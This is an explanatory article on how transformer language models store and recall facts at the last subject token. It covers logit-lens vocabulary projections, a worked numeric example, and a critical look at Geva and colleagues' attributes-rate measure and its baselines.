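# Reading attributes from subject tokens: what vocabulary projections show about enrichment in language models

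## What it means to say that a subject representation is enriched

Subject enrichment is a proposed step in how language models recall facts. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) proposes that when a model processes a name, its earlier layers load many facts about the named thing into the internal state at the end of the name, and later layers then pick out the one fact the sentence requires. Part of the evidence comes from converting that internal state into a ranked list of words. For "Iron Man", the words near the top include "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark".

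One of their examples is the unfinished sentence "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". Such a fact has three parts: the subject ("Beats Music"), the relation ("is owned by") and the attribute ("Apple"). The word "Apple" doesn't appear in the prompt, so the model has to supply it from its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The open question is where in the computation it does this, and in what form.

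### From tokens to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A rare name such as "Pietro Mennea" breaks into several tokens ("Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea"). Geva and colleagues studied a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, which are both small by current standards and have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens each. If each word in "Beats Music is owned by" is one token, the text has five positions. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes the five vectors through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2, 28 in GPT-J).

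A layer adds to these vectors and never overwrites them. Write $x_i^{\ell}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. Then

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the layer's attention sublayer and $m_i^{\ell}$ the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayer. The formula leaves out some rescaling steps. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll the formula all the way down: the residual stream at any layer equals the token's embedding plus everything that the sublayers have written so far. So whatever the vector at "Music" holds after layer 20 either came with the embedding or came from one of forty sublayer outputs. There is no other source.

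Attention sublayers move information between positions. Each sublayer has several heads. At each position, a head computes weights over the positions available to it, then takes a weighted sum of transformed copies of their vectors. A mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so information flows only from left to right.

MLP sublayers work on each position separately:

$$m_i^{\ell} = W_F^{\ell}\,\sigma\big(W_I^{\ell}(a_i^{\ell} + x_i^{\ell-1})\big)$$

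Here $W_I$ and $W_F$ are weight matrices and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives an idealised example of how two matrices could hold a fact. By the time the MLP acts on the second token of "Michael Jordan", an attention head has brought over the information that the previous token was "Michael". The first matrix responds strongly to the combination of the two names, and the nonlinearity suppresses weak, accidental responses. The second matrix converts the strong response into a vector that points towards "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player", and the layer adds that vector to the residual stream. The example simplifies real models, which spread such associations over many neurons, but it shows what "adding attributes" means in a system that only transforms and sums vectors.

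After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns each vector into one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model does this at every position, so it uses the vector at "by" to predict the word after "by" and the vector at "Music" to predict the word after "Music". The vector at "Music" may also hold information for later positions.

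The mask is also why researchers look at the last token of the subject. The vector at "Beats" is the same whether the next words are "Music" or "per minute". Only the vector at "Music" can depend on the whole name, so this vector, at whichever layer is under study, is called the "subject representation". Geva and colleagues tested this choice in GPT-2 by blocking attention from the final position of the prompt to every subject token but one. The model usually still made the same prediction when the remaining token was the last one, but the probability of the right answer typically fell by 50 to 100% when it was an earlier one.

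The vector at "Music" cannot depend on "is owned by" either, since those words come later. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) point out in *Summing Up The Facts* that any enrichment there happens before the model has processed the relation. Any information about Apple in the vector was therefore added without a signal that ownership would matter. This holds only when the subject comes first. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the relation precedes the name and can shape the subject representation, so finding "German" there is weaker evidence that the model adds attributes whether or not they are needed.

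### The three-step account

In Geva and colleagues' account of recall, the model enriches the representation at the last subject token with many attributes across the early layers, mostly through MLP sublayers. Meanwhile, information about the relation reaches the last position of the prompt, which is "by" in the example. In the upper layers, attention heads at that position then use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject representation. More recent descriptions, such as *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026), add a preliminary step in which early attention layers gather the pieces of the name into its final token.

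Geva and colleagues focused on the subject because of results from an intervention they call attention knockout. For each model, they took about 1,200 prompts that it completes correctly and changed the mask so that the last position could not attend to the subject in a window of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J). With the window in the middle-upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking the non-subject positions, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45%, and did so at earlier layers. Some of the 60% drop has little to do with the subject, because these models depend heavily on the first position of a text, whatever token is there. When the researchers left that position open, the drop was at most 40%. The effects of blocking the non-subject and subject positions still peaked in that order.

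The effect does not seem limited to GPT models, or even to transformers. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) reports a similar drop in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, which are state-space models. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tracked the last position layer by layer in Llama-3.2-3B and found the expected sequence. At layer 16, the relation word was the top candidate in 43% of English prompts, and the correct answer then replaced it increasingly often up to layer 21.

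Knockout shows that something the answer depends on passes directly from the subject to the last position at those depths, but it doesn't show what that something is. It need not even be a true fact. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that in LLaMA-3-8B, the flow from subject to last token is just as strong when the model hallucinates an answer from its associations with the subject as when it answers correctly.

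To find out what attention passes to the last position, Geva and colleagues checked whether the top-scoring word in each attention sublayer's output there was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2, this happened in at least one layer for 68% of the prompts, compared with 31% for MLP sublayers. When it happened in an attention sublayer, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words scored by the subject representation, so the attention heads select words rather than just copying the subject's top one. For nearly a third of the correct answers, no attention sublayer had the answer as its top-scoring word, and the account explains less about those cases.

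Chughtai and colleagues, working mainly with Pythia-2.8B, found that extraction is less selective than a query that returns one matching item. Some heads extract the same kind of attribute from a subject regardless of the prompt, so they still promote "basketball" on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads attend to the relation and promote many candidate answers of the right type, largely regardless of the subject. The correct answer scores highest because the heads' contributions add up on it. This finding changes the last step of the account but still relies on an enriched subject. In one way it relies on enrichment more, since heads that extract a player's sport when the prompt doesn't call for it need a representation from which the sport can be extracted.

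### Readability, presence, construction and use

"The subject representation is enriched" can mean at least four things, and an experiment that supports one of them may provide no evidence about the others.

1. *Readability*: when someone projects the subject representation onto the vocabulary, words related to the subject score high.
2. *Presence*: the representation carries information about specific attributes, for instance that Apple, and not some other company, owns Beats Music.
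3. *Construction*: the model's layers added that information, and it was not already in the token embeddings of the name.
4. *Use*: later computation reads the information from the subject representation in order to answer.

The claims get harder to establish as the list goes on, though they do not nest perfectly. For example, information can be present without being readable.

A vocabulary projection measures readability. The simplest version, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix to a middle layer as if it were the last. Geva and colleagues scored the resulting word lists with a measure they call the attributes rate. Their examples show that readable words need not reflect specific facts about the subject. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top words in GPT-2 include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand", "Bangkok" and "Buddhist". A vector that encoded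 little more than "Southeast Asia, politics" might produce a similar list. The list for "Iron Man" begins with "3" and "2", which look like guesses at the next token, since the name often continues into a film title.

The word list can also miss an attribute that the representation contains, because the model may encode it along directions that the unembedding matrix does not pick up. Geva and colleagues call the projection an approximation, and a poorer one in early layers. This is a problem because they place most of the enrichment in those layers.

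Finding an attribute in a subject representation does not show where the information came from. Geva and colleagues found an attention head in GPT-2 whose weights map the single token "van" to "Dutch", "Netherlands" and "Amsterdam". The representation of Philippus van Limborch, a Dutch theologian, could therefore carry "Dutch" because of that one token, even if the model had not recognised him. Attention can also copy the content of one name token's embedding to the position of another, so the vector at the last token can gain information that was already present elsewhere in the name. For construction in the relevant sense, the layers must add information that the separate tokens do not already provide.

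The construction claim also doesn't specify which sublayers are responsible. Geva and colleagues attribute enrichment to the early MLPs, based on experiments that switch sublayers off. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) corrupted the subject and then restored one component at a time at the subject's last token. Restoring early MLP layers did most to recover the answer in GPT and LLaMA models, whereas early attention layers mattered most in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model distilled onto Qwen. If that is right, the MLP part of the account applies only to some model families, and enrichment could still occur in the others.

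Use is the hardest of the four to establish. Barez and colleagues warn that a representation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses, and that decoding this information shows at most that it can be recovered. Philosophers of AI make the same distinction. Harding (2023), as discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), proposes that a system represents something only if its internal state carries the information and the system uses that information to perform the task at hand. Use therefore depends on the task. When a sentence is about ownership, a model might read "Apple" from the vector at "Music" but never read the company's founding date from it, even if both are there. Evidence that a model uses one attribute does not show that it uses the others on the word list.

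Of the properties in the list, a projection directly tests only readability. An observer multiplies a copy of the vector by the unembedding matrix. The model never does this to the vector at layer 20, so the result cannot show what the model does with that vector. A word list can still make presence more plausible, and a score that rises across layers can suggest construction, but other experiments must rule out alternative explanations for each.

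An enrichment *stage* requires presence, construction and use, and the layers that write the attributes into the subject representation must also come before the layers in which the last position reads them. Readability is not required, since a model could in principle enrich its subjects in a form that no projection can decode. It is less clear how sharp the boundary between writing and reading must be. Hochman and colleagues note that "retrieval" could mean either a gradual build-up over a range of layers or the point at which the representation becomes sufficient for the answer. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, they found that this point fell between layers 4 and 5 on average, but as late as layer 15 or 20 for some facts. Writing could therefore precede reading for every fact even if the model has no single layer where it switches from enrichment to extraction for all of them.

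## Projecting the last subject token onto the vocabulary

Geva and colleagues got their word lists with the logit lens, the simplest vocabulary projection. It requires no training and no labelled data, only a model whose weights and internal states a researcher can access. For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the steps are:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the residual stream at every position after every layer.
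2. Keep only the vectors at the last subject token, "Music". In GPT-2 there are 48 of them, one per layer.
3. Apply the model's final normalisation to each vector. This is the rescaling that the model performs just before it produces its output.
4. Multiply each result by the unembedding matrix, which gives about 50,000 logits per layer.
5. Sort the tokens by logit and keep the top 50 or so.
6. Remove stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of") and word fragments, then read what is left.

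As a formula, the logit of token $v$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$z_v^{\ell} = u_v \cdot N(x_s^{\ell}) + b_v$$

where $x_s^{\ell}$ is the vector at the last subject token, $N$ is the final normalisation, $u_v$ is the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to $v$, and $b_v$ is a bias that only some models have. Softmax would turn the logits into probabilities without changing their order.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) derives the logit lens from the model's own computation. To get its logits, the model adds the updates from all later layers to the vector after layer $\ell$, then normalises and unembeds the sum. The logit lens sets those later updates to zero, so the reading at layer 20 is the prediction the model would make if layers 21 to 48 added nothing.

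At "Music", the projection gives an unfinished prediction of the token after "Music". Nothing in the formula selects for attributes, so the list can be read as a description of the subject only if words associated with the subject also score high in that prediction.

### Where the method came from and why it works

The name and the method come from *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post tracks GPT-2's next-token predictions layer by layer at each position of an ordinary text. The predictions were sometimes nonsense in early layers, then became words of roughly the right kind, and then came close to the final prediction. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top prediction was first "oreceptor" and only later "oregressive".

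A few months earlier, Kao, Wu and colleagues had done nearly the same thing with BERT, a model that fills in masked words (*BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, 2020). They fed each layer's vectors into BERT's output layer, which had received only last-layer vectors in training. In most of the models they tried, this recovered more than 80% of the input tokens from the middle layers.

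nostalgebraist points out that a model could rotate its vectors arbitrarily at every layer and still perform the same computation, which would make the lens produce gibberish. nostalgebraist offers two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. First, each layer adds its output to a shared vector, so by default the content of that vector stays in the same coordinates. Second, developers usually train transformers with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few drastic ones.

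These reasons make it plausible that the lens works for a given model, but they do not guarantee it. Kao and colleagues note that the base and large versions of BERT both have the additive structure, yet the output layer recovers very different amounts of the input from their early layers. Belrose and colleagues report that the lens often fails to give plausible predictions for GPT-Neo, BLOOM and a small OPT model, so they developed the tuned lens. Good readings from GPT-2 are therefore no evidence that the same method suits another model.

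### A worked example

Suppose a model has a three-dimensional residual stream, two layers and a vocabulary of five tokens. All the numbers are invented. The prompt is "Beats Music", and the vector at "Music" starts as the token's embedding, $(2, -2, 1)$. Layer 1 adds $(0, 4, 0)$, which gives $(2, 2, 1)$. Layer 2 adds $(0, 4, 2)$, which gives $(2, 6, 3)$.

If we leave out the normalisation and the bias for now, each logit is the dot product of the current vector with the token's row of the unembedding matrix. After layer 2, the logit for "Apple" is $0 \times 2 + 2 \times 6 + 0 \times 3 = 12$.

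| Token | Row of the unembedding matrix | Logit before layer 1 | Logit after layer 1 | Logit after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| festival | (2, 0, 1) | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| hockey | (1, −1, −1) | 3 | −1 | −7 |
| song | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| the | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Apple | (0, 2, 0) | −4 | 4 | 12 |

"Apple" rises from fifth place to third and then to first. Because the vector is a sum, the logit is too, with the embedding contributing −4 and each layer contributing 8. Concretely, a layer "adds an attribute" when it adds a vector that has a positive dot product with the attribute's row.

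The same two updates also raise "song" from 2 to 10, although the song itself did not change. The rows for "song" and "Apple" overlap in the second coordinate, so increasing that coordinate raises both. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a real model, since the larger GPT-2 has to fit about 50,000 tokens into 1,600 dimensions.

### Choices that change the list

Researchers differ on the normalisation. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, define the logit lens with the model's own final normalisation, as Belrose and colleagues do. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the projection without any. Geva and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations for brevity. To see what is at stake, write out the version that GPT-2 uses, called LayerNorm:

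$$N(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's coordinates, $\gamma$ is a learned gain for each coordinate, $\beta$ is a learned shift, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate.

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) leaves out LayerNorm and argues that this is justified because LayerNorm changes only a vector's magnitude, not its direction. That is true of the division by $\sigma$, which scales all logits by the same factor and so changes the probabilities but not the order of the list. In the worked example, softmax on the raw logits after layer 2 gives "Apple" a probability of about 88%. Dividing the vector by its root mean square (about 4.04) first, as many newer models do in place of LayerNorm, lowers this to about 50%.

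The gains, however, can reorder the tokens. If $\gamma$ doubles the first coordinate and leaves the others unchanged, then after layer 2 "song" scores 14 and "Apple" scores 12 (before any division), which changes the top token. Subtracting the mean can also reorder tokens. nostalgebraist's original plots used the standardised vector without the learned gain and shift.

The shift $\beta$ and the output bias $b_v$ each add a fixed amount to a token's logit, whatever the subject or layer, so they raise or lower the same tokens in every list. If a word ranks high for Sukarno, Iron Man and a brand of car, these constants may be the reason.

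Comparing the lens's output at the last layer with the model's actual logits catches most mistakes in this part of the procedure. The two must match, because there are no later updates to set to zero. If they differ, the code has left out a component or applied one twice. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, avoids normalising twice by normalising a vector only if it did not already come out of a normalisation layer.

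Models also differ in whether they have one token matrix or two. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens at the start and to score them at the end. GPT-J has separate matrices, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. Both designs are still in use. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 as models with one matrix and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B as models with two.

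When a model shares one matrix for embedding and unembedding, projecting the raw embedding mostly returns the input token itself, so a list taken before layer 1 of GPT-2 should start with "Music". There is no reason to expect this with separate matrices, so the lowest rows of the two models are not comparable. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) compared two versions of OLMo-1B and found that early layers were harder to read in the one with a shared matrix. Even with a tuned lens, predictions from the input layer were about 9.2 bits away from the final prediction in that version and 7.0 bits away in the other.

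A ranking of 50,000 tokens is too long to read, as Dar and colleagues remark, and the top token alone is often uninformative, so the number of tokens to inspect is a compromise. Geva and colleagues take the top 50, or 0.1% of the vocabulary. The attribute that the model later extracts has an average rank of about 1,000, so this cutoff can easily exclude it.

A list of 50 tokens also contains fewer than 50 distinct words, because the vocabulary has separate entries for "Hockey" and "hockey", and for versions of a word with and without a leading space.

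Filtering makes the lists readable, but a filter that removes word fragments can also remove evidence, since a model's answer may itself be a fragment, such as "Wash" for "Washington". The order of steps also matters. Filtering first and then taking the top 50 tokens gives a full list that reaches further down the ranking, while taking the top 50 first and then filtering may leave only 20 words. Two published lists are comparable only if they were made with the same filter and the same order of steps.

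### Word order and the position of the reading

*PatchLens* (2026), an account of such methods for non-experts, points out that a researcher can apply the lens at any position. At the last subject token, the words after the name cannot affect the reading, because attention runs only backwards. Running ten different relations after the same subject therefore gives only one distinct observation of its representation.

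Words before the subject do affect what the projection shows. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer model from Google, prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Across the 25 US cities for which the model answered correctly, the right state entered the logit lens's top five at the city's token at a median layer of 22. (With the Jacobian lens, it did so around layer 7.) A wrong state taken from another prompt did not enter the top five at any layer.

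The control rules out the possibility that the lens was showing US states in general. But "the state containing" comes before "Dallas", so the model had already processed a request for a state when it reached the city. Repeating the reading with the city at the start of the prompt would test whether the model adds "Texas" to "Dallas" without such a request. Geva and colleagues' dataset contains both orders, so the same caution applies to its prompts that put the request before the subject.

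### The readings behind the enrichment claim

Geva and colleagues began with lists like the following, which show some of the top-scoring tokens for three subjects. Layer 40 of 48 in GPT-2 and layer 22 of 28 in GPT-J are both about four fifths of the way through.

| Subject | Model and layer | Some of the top-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Iron Man | GPT-2, layer 40 | 3, 2, Marvel, Ultron, comics, armor, Tony, Stark |
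| Sukarno | GPT-2, layer 40 | Indonesia, Buddhist, Thailand, Palace, Bangkok, Jakarta |
| Joe Montana | GPT-J, layer 22 | career, football, NFL, retired, quarterback, throws |

The list for Joe Montana, an American football player, is good evidence that the model has combined the parts of the name. The last token, "Montana", would normally suggest the US state, but the published words are about football. Similarly, the words for "Iron Man" are about a comic-book character, not metal. Projecting the tokens separately would probably not produce these words.

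It is less clear whether the lists contain facts about the individual. Every word shown for Montana would suit any retired quarterback, and the published examples don't include his main team, the San Francisco 49ers. "Stark" and "Ultron" are more specific, since they belong to Iron Man's story and few others.

"Thailand" and "Bangkok" are wrong for Sukarno, who was Indonesian. The overlap in the worked example suggests that the layers may write something specific to Indonesia, which also raises the scores of words for nearby countries because their rows are similar. The wrong words therefore don't necessarily mean that the model placed him only roughly in Southeast Asia.

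The layer-by-layer lists show more of the process. The selection below comes from the lists for Mark Messier, a Canadian ice hockey player, after Geva and colleagues removed stopwords and word fragments.

| Model | Layer | Some of the top-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 25 | Jr, Sr, era, MP, Clarence, stars, Architects |
| GPT-2 | 35 | Hockey, Jr, NHL, Rangers, Canucks, Islanders, Leafs, Oilers |
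| GPT-2 | 40 | NHL, Jr, Canucks, retired, Toronto, Islanders, Leafs, Oilers |
| GPT-J | 13 | Jr, Archives, ice, Jersey, age, career |
| GPT-J | 17 | hockey, NHL, Jr, Canadian, Toronto |
| GPT-J | 22 | NHL, hockey, Jr, Foundation, Award, http |

In both models, hockey goes from nearly absent to dominant within ten layers. The enrichment account predicts this pattern.

The lists from the middle layers fit the account less well. At layer 25, more than halfway through GPT-2, the leading tokens for Messier are "Jr" and "Sr". These tend to follow a man's full name in English text, like the "3" and "2" after "Iron Man", but they are not attributes of Messier. At the same layer, the list for "iPod Classic" has "Edition", "Series" and "Mini", which look like parts of product names, and "Apple" is in the published list only from layer 35. Since the lens computes an unfinished next-token prediction,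 we should expect such continuations to take up places in the list that attributes could otherwise fill. "Jr" is in all six lists for Messier, so the hockey words appear alongside the predicted continuations and do not replace them.

The team names have the same weakness as "Thailand". Messier played for the Oilers, the Rangers and the Canucks, but never for the Islanders or the Maple Leafs. If the published lists are ordered by score, both of those teams rank above the Oilers at layers 35 and 40, although he spent twelve seasons with the Oilers. The lists clearly support the claim that the representation encodes "hockey player", but they are only weak evidence that it also encodes which teams he played for.

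The published list for GPT-2 at layer 25 has no clear hockey word, which is odd if the early MLP sublayers do most of the enrichment. The early layers may have written the information in a form that the lens doesn't detect, or the layers between 25 and 35 may have written it, and the lists would look the same in either case.

Geva and colleagues selected all of these examples from much larger samples. The examples show that a subject representation can yield a list full of related words, but not how often it does.

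## Scoring a reading with the attributes rate

Geva and colleagues score the lists automatically with the attributes rate, which is the share of the top 50 projected tokens that also belong to a set of words from Wikipedia text about the subject. Anyone who knows ice hockey can see that "NHL" and "Oilers" suit Mark Messier, but checking 50 tokens by hand for 1,200 subjects at 48 layers would take almost three million such judgements. People also often disagree about how closely two words are related, especially when one is a noun and the other a verb.

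### Building the candidate set

The words that count as attributes of a subject form its candidate set. To build one, Geva and colleagues use the subject's name as a search query on English Wikipedia (in a copy from October 2021) and take the 100 paragraphs with the highest BM25 scores. BM25 is a standard formula for ranking texts by the words they share with a query. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) gives a version of it that simplifies to

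$$\text{score} = \sum_{i} \ln\frac{N + 1}{n_i + 0.5} \cdot \frac{f_i}{f_i + k_1 L}$$

The sum runs over the words of the query, $N$ is the number of paragraphs in the collection, and $n_i$ is the number that contain word $i$. The logarithm gives more weight to rare words. In a collection of a million paragraphs, a word that occurs in 100 of them gets a weight of about 9.2, and a word that occurs in 100,000 gets about 2.3.

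The fraction on the right depends on $f_i$, the number of times the word occurs in the paragraph, and on $L = 1 - b + b\,r$, where $r$ is the paragraph's length divided by the average length. The constant $k_1$ controls how quickly repetition stops helping, and $b$ controls how much length matters. With $k_1 = 1.2$ and a paragraph of average length, one occurrence gives 0.45, three give 0.71 and ten give 0.89.

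BM25 ignores word order and accepts partial matches. For "2020 Summer Olympics" it can return a paragraph about the 2004 games because both names include "Summer Olympics". Geva and colleagues therefore keep only paragraphs with the subject's exact name in the text or in the page or section title. This leaves an average of 58.1 paragraphs per subject for GPT-2 and 54.3 for GPT-J.

They then split these paragraphs into tokens and remove duplicates, stopwords and any token with fewer than three characters. The resulting candidate set $A_s$ has about 1,154 tokens on average for GPT-2's subjects and 1,073 for GPT-J's. If $T_{50}$ is the set of the 50 top-scoring tokens in a projection, then

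$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|T_{50} \cap A_s|}{50}$$

Each token that the two sets share adds two percentage points, so a rate of 50% means 25 hits.

This recipe can count words as hits even when they aren't attributes of the subject. The exact-name filter can't separate subjects that share a name. "Iron Man" is also a song by Black Sabbath, so words about heavy metal may enter the superhero's candidate set. The recipe also doesn't remove the name itself. "iPod" is near the top of the published list for "iPod Classic", and it counts as a hit although it only repeats part of the input. The length filter removes only the shortest word fragments. Of the four tokens in "Pietro Mennea", it removes "ro" but keeps "Piet", "Men" and "nea".

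"Jr" and "3" are too short to be candidates, so they can never be hits. If they stay in the projected list, they lower the rate by taking up places. Geva and colleagues describe how they clean the candidate set but do not specify whether they clean the projected list the same way before counting. Anyone who repeats the measurement has to make that choice and should report it.

### The rise to nearly 50%

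Geva and colleagues applied the measure to prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements that Meng and colleagues released in 2022. They used only the prompts that each model completes correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. For each prompt they computed the attributes rate after every layer at four positions: the first subject token, the last subject token, the token right after the subject, and the last token of the prompt.

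At the last subject token, the average rate rises through the layers and comes close to 50% in both models. In the middle and upper layers, it is well above the rate at the other three positions. Blocking attention to the subject harms the prediction most in these same layers.

Because all four positions share the same candidate set, the comparison shows that the set isn't so broad that any list of words would score 50%. It is weaker evidence about where the model keeps its information. The next token after "Beats Music is" will often be "a" or "the", which are stopwords, so the vector at "is" could hold a lot of information about the company and still score low. When the name has several tokens, the first subject token is a cleaner comparison, because the vector there cannot depend on the rest of the name. Its low rate suggests that the high rate depends on more than the start of the name.

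A curve could also rise because the lens approximates later layers better than early ones. Geva and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole trend, because the rate is low at the embeddings and still rises in the last few layers, where the approximation is best. The argument about the last layers is reasonable, but the low rate at the embeddings is weaker evidence, at least for GPT-2, where projecting an embedding mostly returns the input token, whatever else the vector holds.

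### What the name's own tokens score

Some of the hits might come from the name's token embeddings alone, before any layer processes them. To check this, Geva and colleagues projected these static embeddings onto the vocabulary and scored the resulting token lists against the same candidate sets. They did this for each token's embedding separately and for their average.

| Reading | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
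|---|---|---|
| Average of the name's token embeddings | 4.1% | 11.5% |
| Best single token of the name | 19.3% | 28.6% |
| Subject representation, upper layers | close to 50% | close to 50% |

The best single token is a demanding baseline because it is the token that scores highest for each subject. The subject representation starts from the embedding of the last token, which can only score the same or lower. The layers therefore raise the rate by at least about 30 points in GPT-2, from about 10 hits to 25, and by at least about 20 points in GPT-J, from about 14 hits to 25. The increase is substantial, but in GPT-J one token of the name already accounts for more than half of the final score.

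Averaging the tokens does much worse, probably because the vectors for "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea" have little in common and their average does not point towards anything specific. The low score shows that averaging the pieces of a name does not produce a list of related words. But an attention head can also transform a vector while copying it, as the GPT-2 head that maps "van" to "Dutch" does, so the gap between 4.1% and 50% does not show that the model recognised the name as a whole.

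### The chance level and why it is too lenient

To interpret a rate, a reader needs to know what an uninformative list would score. Suppose that someone draws 50 tokens at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000. Each has a probability of 1,154 in 50,000 of being in an average candidate set, so the expected rate is

$$\frac{1{,}154}{50{,}000} \approx 2.3\%$$

The chance rate for GPT-J is about 2.1%. In GPT-2, a random list would have 1.15 hits on average, and fewer than one in a hundred would have five or more. A rate near 50% is more than twenty times the chance rate. The best single name token also scores well above chance, by a factor of about eight in GPT-2.

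Random tokens are a weak baseline, though, because much of the vocabulary consists of word fragments, symbols, code and rare strings that seldom occur in an encyclopedia. A candidate set consists largely of ordinary English words from about 55 paragraphs, such as "career", "National" and "Award", and the lens also tends to return ordinary words. To take invented numbers, suppose that a projection returned random picks from 5,000 common words, 800 of which were in the subject's candidate set. The list would score 16% without containing any information about the subject. Scoring the same list against the candidate set of a similar subject, such as another hockey player, would give a stricter baseline.

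A hit that isn't due to chance may still not be an attribute. A word enters the candidate set because it occurs in a paragraph that mentions the subject, and nobody checks how the two are related. Geva and colleagues describe the candidates as "likely" to be attributes, which seems optimistic for a set of more than a thousand words.

Messier's list shows how far the two can differ. Geva and colleagues published twelve of his top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2: "NHL", "Hockey", "Jr", "Canucks", "retired", "hockey", "Toronto", "Sr", "Islanders", "Leafs", "jersey" and "Oilers". "Jr" and "Sr" are too short to count. The other ten could all plausibly occur in Wikipedia paragraphs that mention Messier, since articles about a hockey player name opponents as well as his own teams. If they do, this part of the list would score ten out of twelve, or 83%.

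A stricter count gives a lower number. It counts "Hockey" and "hockey" as one word and excludes the Islanders and the Leafs, since he never played for either team. It also excludes "Toronto", which presumably refers to the Leafs, and "jersey", which fits any player. That leaves "NHL", "hockey", "Canucks", "retired" and "Oilers", and only the two team names distinguish him from most other former professionals. The same list could therefore be reported as a score of 83% or as two specific facts.

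### How the settings and the sample affect the score

The attributes rate depends on several choices unrelated to the model's knowledge. One is $k$, the number of tokens to keep. If $k$ were 50,000, the list would contain the whole vocabulary, and every subject with a candidate set of average size would score 2.3%. The rate must therefore fall eventually as $k$ grows. It may not be highest for very small $k$, since likely continuations such as "3" after "Iron Man" can rank first. Geva and colleagues report the rate only for $k = 50$, so it is unclear how much the result depends on $k$.

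With $k$ at 50, the rate also cannot measure how many attributes a representation holds. A list with 25 hits covers about 2% of an average candidate set, and a perfect list would cover only 4%. A high rate means that the top-ranked words mostly fit the subject's topic, but the attribute that correctly completes the prompt may not be among them.

The size of the candidate set matters just as much. The chance level is 0.6% for a subject with 300 candidates and 4% for one with 2,000. Taking 200 paragraphs per subject instead of 100 would enlarge most sets and raise most rates without any change to the model.

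Fame can therefore raise the rate in two ways. Wikipedia has more paragraphs that mention a famous subject, so the subject's candidate set tends to be larger, and a language model has probably read more about it. An average over all subjects can't separate these effects. Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, avoid part of the problem by keeping only the 1,200 most frequent tokens for each subject. This makes subjects easier to compare but favours general words over rare and specific ones. The chance level still varies between models. With 1,200 candidates, it is 2.4% in GPT-2 but almost 3.8% in Llama 2, whose vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens.

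The CounterFact subjects vary greatly in fame. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025) used 2019 Wikipedia page views to estimate how well known each subject is in the 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 answers correctly. Their 2024 preprint reports that 437 subjects had more than 10,000 views and about 365 had fewer than 1,000, including 61 with no more than 100. Geva and colleagues give only the overall average attributes rate, which is nearly 50%. Plotting the rate separately for these groups would show whether it differs greatly between them.

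### What the restriction to correct answers does

Geva and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answers correctly, because they wanted cases in which it extracts an attribute. This makes sense for a study of extraction, but it means that they measured the attributes rate only on subjects about which the model gets at least one thing right, with no unfamiliar subjects for comparison. If the rate were just as high for names that the model barely knows, it would be measuring something other than stored facts.

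A correct answer also doesn't guarantee that the model recalled a fact. Saynova and colleagues tested the prompts for two shortcuts:

- *Prompt bias*: the wording suggests the answer without the subject. To detect it, they replaced the subject with a word such as "She" or "It" and checked whether the answer was still among the model's top ten predictions. They flagged "MacApp, a product created by", which GPT-2 completes with "Apple".
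- *Name bias*: the form of a person's name suggests the answer. Here they asked the model in which country or city the name is common. They flagged a prompt about the citizenship of Giuseppe Angeli, which GPT-2 completes with "Italy".

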